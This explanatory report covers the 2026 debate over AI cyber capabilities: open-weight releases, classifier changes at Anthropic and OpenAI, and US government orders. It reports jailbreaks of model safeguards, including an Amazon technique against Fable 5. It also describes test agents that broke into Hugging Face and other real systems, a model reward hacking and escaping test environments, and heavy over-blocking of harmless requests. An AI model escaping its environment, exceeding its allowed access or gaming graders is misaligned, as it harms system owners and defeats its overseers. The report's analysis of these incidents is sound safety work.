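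People can also get this skill cheaply from GLM-5.3, without stealing or retraining another developer's model. In one Anthropic experiment, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned two publicly known faults into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention, eight hours of model time and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Leaving cyber tasks out of a closed model's training now does very little to keep skill at that level from people who want it.

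### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. AISI points out that organisations can run them without sending data to the developer and adapt them to particular tasks. They pay only for computing, and no company can change or discontinue the model they depend on. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

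Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that receive little attention, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a software library is unlikely to get into a programme for trusted defenders. Classifiers on hosted models also block some legitimate security work.

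Developers are also more likely to keep publishing weights because they can do so without giving up their income. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, says in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to Kimi K3 even when other companies host it.

Anthropic accepts that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but argues that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber skill available to malicious people. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past those safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic would rather give powerful models to defenders first, so that they can fix flaws before attackers have the same tools.

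Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. According to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*, Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly asked the US government to consider restricting open releases that depend on unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's evidence on skill has independent support, because CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but the comparison of safeguards has not been independently checked.

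The two sides disagree mainly about who gains more when defenders and attackers get the same model at the same time. An attacker needs only one unrepaired fault, while a defender has to find and repair many, which is a reason to give defenders a head start. But the head start helps only the organisations that get access, and the rest may be worse off if attackers obtain comparable models anyway. The benefits of private use and research do not require a model to be good at cyberattacks, so a developer could in principle keep most of them by removing that skill before publishing the weights.

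### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its missing security data

Moonshot tried this in its next major release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which launched on 23 October 2026. It published the weights on 4 November. The model builds on Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed exploit skill rising steadily during this training. The company traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release and kept the general programming tasks.

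Moonshot tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had up to three attempts to run code of its choosing. Moonshot gave the same test to a version trained without the data removal. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds the scores for Kimi K3 and an open rival from DeepSeek.

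| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data removed | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

This is close to the comparison that Anthropic's system cards lack, between two versions of one model that differ in their cyber training. Removing the security data raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 percent. The version that kept the data scored 57 points higher than Kimi K3, and the version without it still scored about 48 points higher. Most of the exploit skill apparently came from general training, as it had with Opus 5.

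Repeated attempts could close this gap too. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would need five attempts per task instead of three to overtake the other version. That estimate is too low if the released model cannot do some tasks however many attempts it makes.

The figures are Moonshot's own. Outsiders can now test the published model, but to check the difference they would also need the version that kept the security data. The scores measure skill at release and do not show how much of the missing skill retraining would restore. With only 9.5 points to recover, an attacker would have little reason to pay for retraining.

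Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under such a rule, the level of skill a company may publish rises whenever closed models improve. This delays the spread of a dangerous skill but sets no level of skill that must stay unreleased.

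China's government may set stricter limits. In October it proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could affect Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. That would matter more than one company's filter because, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's model already offered anyone more exploit skill than Kimi K3.1 Pro did.

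## The record of changed restrictions

A developer that keeps its weights private can still change what customers may do with the model at any time. Companies announce most of these changes and customers notice many of the rest, so the public record is much fuller than it is for weight theft. The table lists the main changes in 2026 to Anthropic's and OpenAI's hosted models and to the policies behind them.

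| Date in 2026 | Who made the change | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate | Looser |
| June | Anthropic | Replaced a hidden safeguard on Fable 5 with a visible one | More blocking, but in the open |
| 12 June | US government | Barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Tighter |
| 30 June | US government | Lifted that order | Looser |
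| 1 July | Anthropic | Added a stricter cyber classifier to Fable 5 | Tighter |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities | Looser |
| 7 August | Anthropic | Narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier | Looser |
| 10 August | OpenAI | Offered vetted defenders a more permissive model | Looser for some |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Let Fable 5.1 search for vulnerabilities | Looser |
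| November | OpenAI | Set stricter default cyber limits on GPT-6.2 | Tighter |

### Anthropic's blocks and why it narrowed them

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June with a safeguard, hidden from users, that weakened its help with developing frontier language models, because Anthropic did not want rivals to use it for that work. The methods, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, included altering the prompt, steering the model's internal signals and adding a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Users did get a notice when Anthropic's cyber and biology classifiers were triggered.

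Researchers protested, and within 48 hours Anthropic announced that flagged requests would go visibly to Opus 4.8. It apologised for getting the balance wrong (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had originally reasoned that if users are notified when a request is flagged, a determined user can keep rephrasing until the notices stop. A visible safeguard therefore has to cover a wider range of requests to be equally hard to evade. Anthropic warned that the change would bring more false positives, meaning harmless requests blocked by mistake.

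thezvi thought the reversal was right anyway, because a hidden safeguard that affects very few people can make many more suspect that any odd answer is sabotage. The programmer Simon Willison wanted Anthropic to go further. Willison (2026) welcomed the visibility but would have preferred no refusals of this kind at all. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it, according to Fortune (2026).

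Anthropic at first blocked almost every biology question. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. Benign and harmful biology are hard to tell apart. For example, researchers developed captopril, a blood pressure drug, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. On 7 August Anthropic installed a retrained classifier that, in its tests, reduced biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Most everyday health and study questions now get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

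The weaker fallback model for blocked biology requests also improved, from Opus 4.8 in June to Opus 5 by August. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated chemical and biological tests, although Anthropic judged from other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this area. Opus 5 has its own classifiers against weapons work. Still, a company that upgrades its fallback model loosens a restriction even if it doesn't change the classifier that blocks requests.

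Restrictions on cybersecurity followed a similar course. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company's classifiers block on purpose. Because of this margin, a user who finds a small gap in the classifiers usually gets help only with harmless work. Fable 5's margin was much larger than any earlier model's.

A margin of this kind mostly affects honest users. According to thezvi, roughly 5 percent of ordinary queries triggered Fable 5's safeguards. If, for illustration, one request in 1,000 were malicious, at least 49 of every 50 blocked requests would be harmless, even if the classifiers caught every malicious one. Defenders are affected most, because their requests to examine a flaw can look the same as an attacker's.

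Anthropic let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 could not do, but kept blocking searches of compiled programs because attackers search those more often. On 1 September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, although its weights contain more cyber skill than Fable 5's. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, programmers could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session. Requests for exploit writing and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) still went to an Opus model.

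Defenders can also benefit from the skill without using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos 5 and return only a list of flaws or suggested repairs, so customers cannot prompt the model to write an exploit. Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest kind, so it expanded use of Mythos 5 through these products first and promised vetted defenders more direct access later.

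Customers' complaints also led Anthropic to relax its monitoring. Anthropic had required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which helped it investigate jailbreaks. For Fable 5.1, it announced a replacement that stores the data on cloud systems the customer controls and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. The replacement would be phased in from the autumn. Until the replacement was ready, eligible customers could use both models without any data retention, though the classifiers kept running.

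Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, which took effect in February. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy still commits the company to test its models against risk thresholds and publish the findings. Anthropic voluntarily paused some of its work later in the year.

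None of the changes to Anthropic's products gave the public the skills the company considers most dangerous, such as building complete exploits or designing pathogens. They mostly restored ordinary work that the classifiers had blocked by mistake or as a precaution. Counting the changes therefore overstates how often restrictions on dangerous skills were lifted. The changes do show that a restriction set at launch may last only weeks.

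### OpenAI's looser tiers and stricter defaults

OpenAI has mainly loosened restrictions for selected customers. On 10 August it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for vetted defenders. This version of GPT-5.6 Sol is more permissive about cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from leading models.

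Three weeks later OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into attacks without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI let a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, use Astra's full cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI will widen access through a programme called Daybreak Blue once it is confident that Astra can help defenders while limiting the risk.

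OpenAI argues for doing this soon because attackers will get comparable tools. It wants trusted defenders to have them first, according to ITPro, and its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* offers $1 billion in subsidised access and training. Open models have caught up quickly, which supports the argument. OpenAI also has a commercial motive, since it sees cyber defence sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune.

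Ordinary customers got stricter limits over the same period. Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might flag legitimate work.

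In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 with even tighter defaults. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) attributes the change to an internal test on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its own choosing in 53.5 percent of attempts, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI acknowledged that the new limits hinder some legitimate vulnerability research, and that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks. Customers who upgraded therefore got less security help from weights with more attack skill.

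### Safeguards that developers remove for tests

Developers also loosen restrictions for their own use. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, which runs the best-known download site for open-weight models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI was running the models with reduced refusals of cyber requests. The attack happened even though nobody had stolen or released any weights and customers' restrictions had not changed.

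OpenAI afterwards paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It also tested whether its models would target prohibited systems when a task was difficult. National CIO Review reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach decoy targets in 56 percent of these tests, while Astra stayed on its task.

Anthropic had similar incidents. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for evaluation, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. This happened because an outside evaluator's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. On 4 August AISI reported that Mythos 5, also running without those safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had given it internet access.

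According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then added a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, stops the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to practices that include isolating the test from the internet by default, telling the model which targets are in scope, and checking that each challenge is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. The outside and internal evaluations have since resumed.

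These incidents show another way that restrictions can be missing, besides theft, release and changes of policy. A developer that leaves a dangerous skill in the weights has to switch the safeguards off regularly to test how dangerous the skill is, and Anthropic notes that evaluators run such tests many thousands of times. Some of its early-access partners also work with reduced safeguards. Anthropic is building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection. People the developer trusts therefore routinely use the permissive version of a hosted model, and its safety depends on how carefully they set it up.

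Limiting the skill in training would reduce this exposure, since the model would have less of it to misuse during a test. The developer would still need tests to check that the skill was missing.

### Orders and pressure from the US government

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the country. The order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

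The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that by this standard no developer could release a new frontier model, because every safeguard in the industry has narrow gaps.

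Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its products back. The government's first letter gave no specifics. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he wrote that his department had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. CAISI, which is part of the same department, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

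The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Two months later, Anthropic let users look for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, which was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do.

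Anthropic blames part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much effort an attack then requires, and how easily others could find the technique. The first point resembles the comparison with substitutes in "The argument, its premises and its critics". A jailbreak that provides only what a weaker model offers would score low on that point, as the Amazon technique probably would have if Anthropic's tests are right.

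At the government's request, OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 at first to a small group of trusted partners, but it said that such oversight should not become the long-term default, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". NDTV Profit also reports that critics of the June order thought it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. A similar order could not have recalled Kimi K3 once people had downloaded its weights.

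The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about loosening restrictions. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply chain risk, a designation the government usually reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. According to News Anyway, Anthropic was reportedly the first US company to receive it publicly. Anthropic sued in two courts. An appeals court denied it a stay on 8 April, but a federal judge paused the designation with an injunction, and the case was still going on in early July.

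The designation shows that a government can penalize a developer for keeping a restriction. A developer that gives in can change its rules or classifiers quickly. If the weights lacked the skill, the developer could not supply it on demand, and the official would have to wait for further training or go to another company. Limits applied during training therefore offer some protection against pressure on the developer, provided it has time to refuse or go to court.

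### How quickly each kind of limit can change

Deployment restrictions are easy to tighten for the same reason they are easy to loosen. Anthropic withdrew two models from all customers on the day it received the order. A more precise restriction, the classifier that blocked the Amazon technique, took up to 18 days to train and test. Some changes also inconvenience customers. To make distillation harder, Anthropic stopped new accounts from manually editing Claude's earlier context while preserving the record of its reasoning, but it postponed the change for existing accounts because it would break some of their software.

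Changes during training can be quick if the developer notices a problem in time. In February Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview, discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month to repair them, and it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks. In August it reported that it had paused higher-risk environments on unreleased models for several weeks. By then Anthropic had given up its pledge to pause, so a company may still pause without one.

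After a model's release, a developer can change its deployment restrictions more easily than its training. A developer that discovers an unexpected skill can block requests for it within days or weeks, but removing the skill requires either unlearning, which a little fine-tuning can often reverse, or training a replacement model. If the developer left out a useful skill, customers must wait for further training, whereas a developer that restricts the skill with a classifier can give a hospital's security team access the same afternoon.

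Being able to tighten a restriction helps most when harm builds up gradually and the developer can see it. A company that detects a wave of fraud, for example, can close the accounts and block the requests. Tightening helps much less when one successful use would be catastrophic, because the user keeps the answer, and it doesn't help at all against a copy of the weights held by someone else. This favours adjustable restrictions for skills that many customers need and whose misuse does limited harm, and training-side limits for the few skills whose first misuse could kill a great many people.

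### Whether the next model gets the skill back

A limit set in training applies to one set of weights. The developer keeps the data and tasks it left out, or can obtain them again, and may use them to train the next model. The limit therefore carries over to later models only if the developer chooses to repeat it.

No leading developer appears to have announced that it trained a new model on dangerous material it had withheld from an earlier one. But Anthropic's descriptions of its cyber training have changed. In April it said it had tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills, and in July it said only that it had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Omitting the tasks is a weaker measure than trying to reduce the skill. Anthropic may have done both for Opus 5, so the change in wording does not establish a change in practice.

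OpenAI has moved towards specialised training. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, Riley describes a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for authorised vulnerability research. The training is mainly meant to keep the model within the targets a researcher has permission to examine, and OpenAI's safety test for the launch draws on the Hugging Face attack. The training may have changed the model's propensities more than its skill. Even so, the release shows that a developer with a capable general model can readily produce a variant for security work.

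Moonshot trained one version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with security data and one without, and published only the second. Anthropic deliberately reversed its filtering of training tasks for an experiment, training an Opus-class model on 80 reinforcement learning environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found easy to cheat. In simulations the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's production models did not behave this way to the same degree. The experiment studied propensities rather than the recovery of a missing skill, but it shows that a developer can choose to undo its own filtering of training tasks.

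OpenAI has a commercial reason to train for cyber skill, since it wants to sell cyber defence and its customers have asked for models that refuse less. Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep holding back on such training, since Opus 5's weaker exploit skill allowed looser classifiers. That advantage shrinks if general training keeps raising the skill anyway, or if a competitor's open model already offers it.

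Outsiders would also find a reversal in training hard to notice. Users of Fable 5 could see a classifier's effect on their own requests, and they protested within two days once they learned of a safeguard they could not see. Users get no notice when training data changes. Anthropic says it used public, private and synthetic data for Opus 5 and filtered it in several ways, but it does not list the subjects it removed. The same description could still be accurate if the next model were trained on material left out of Opus 5's data.
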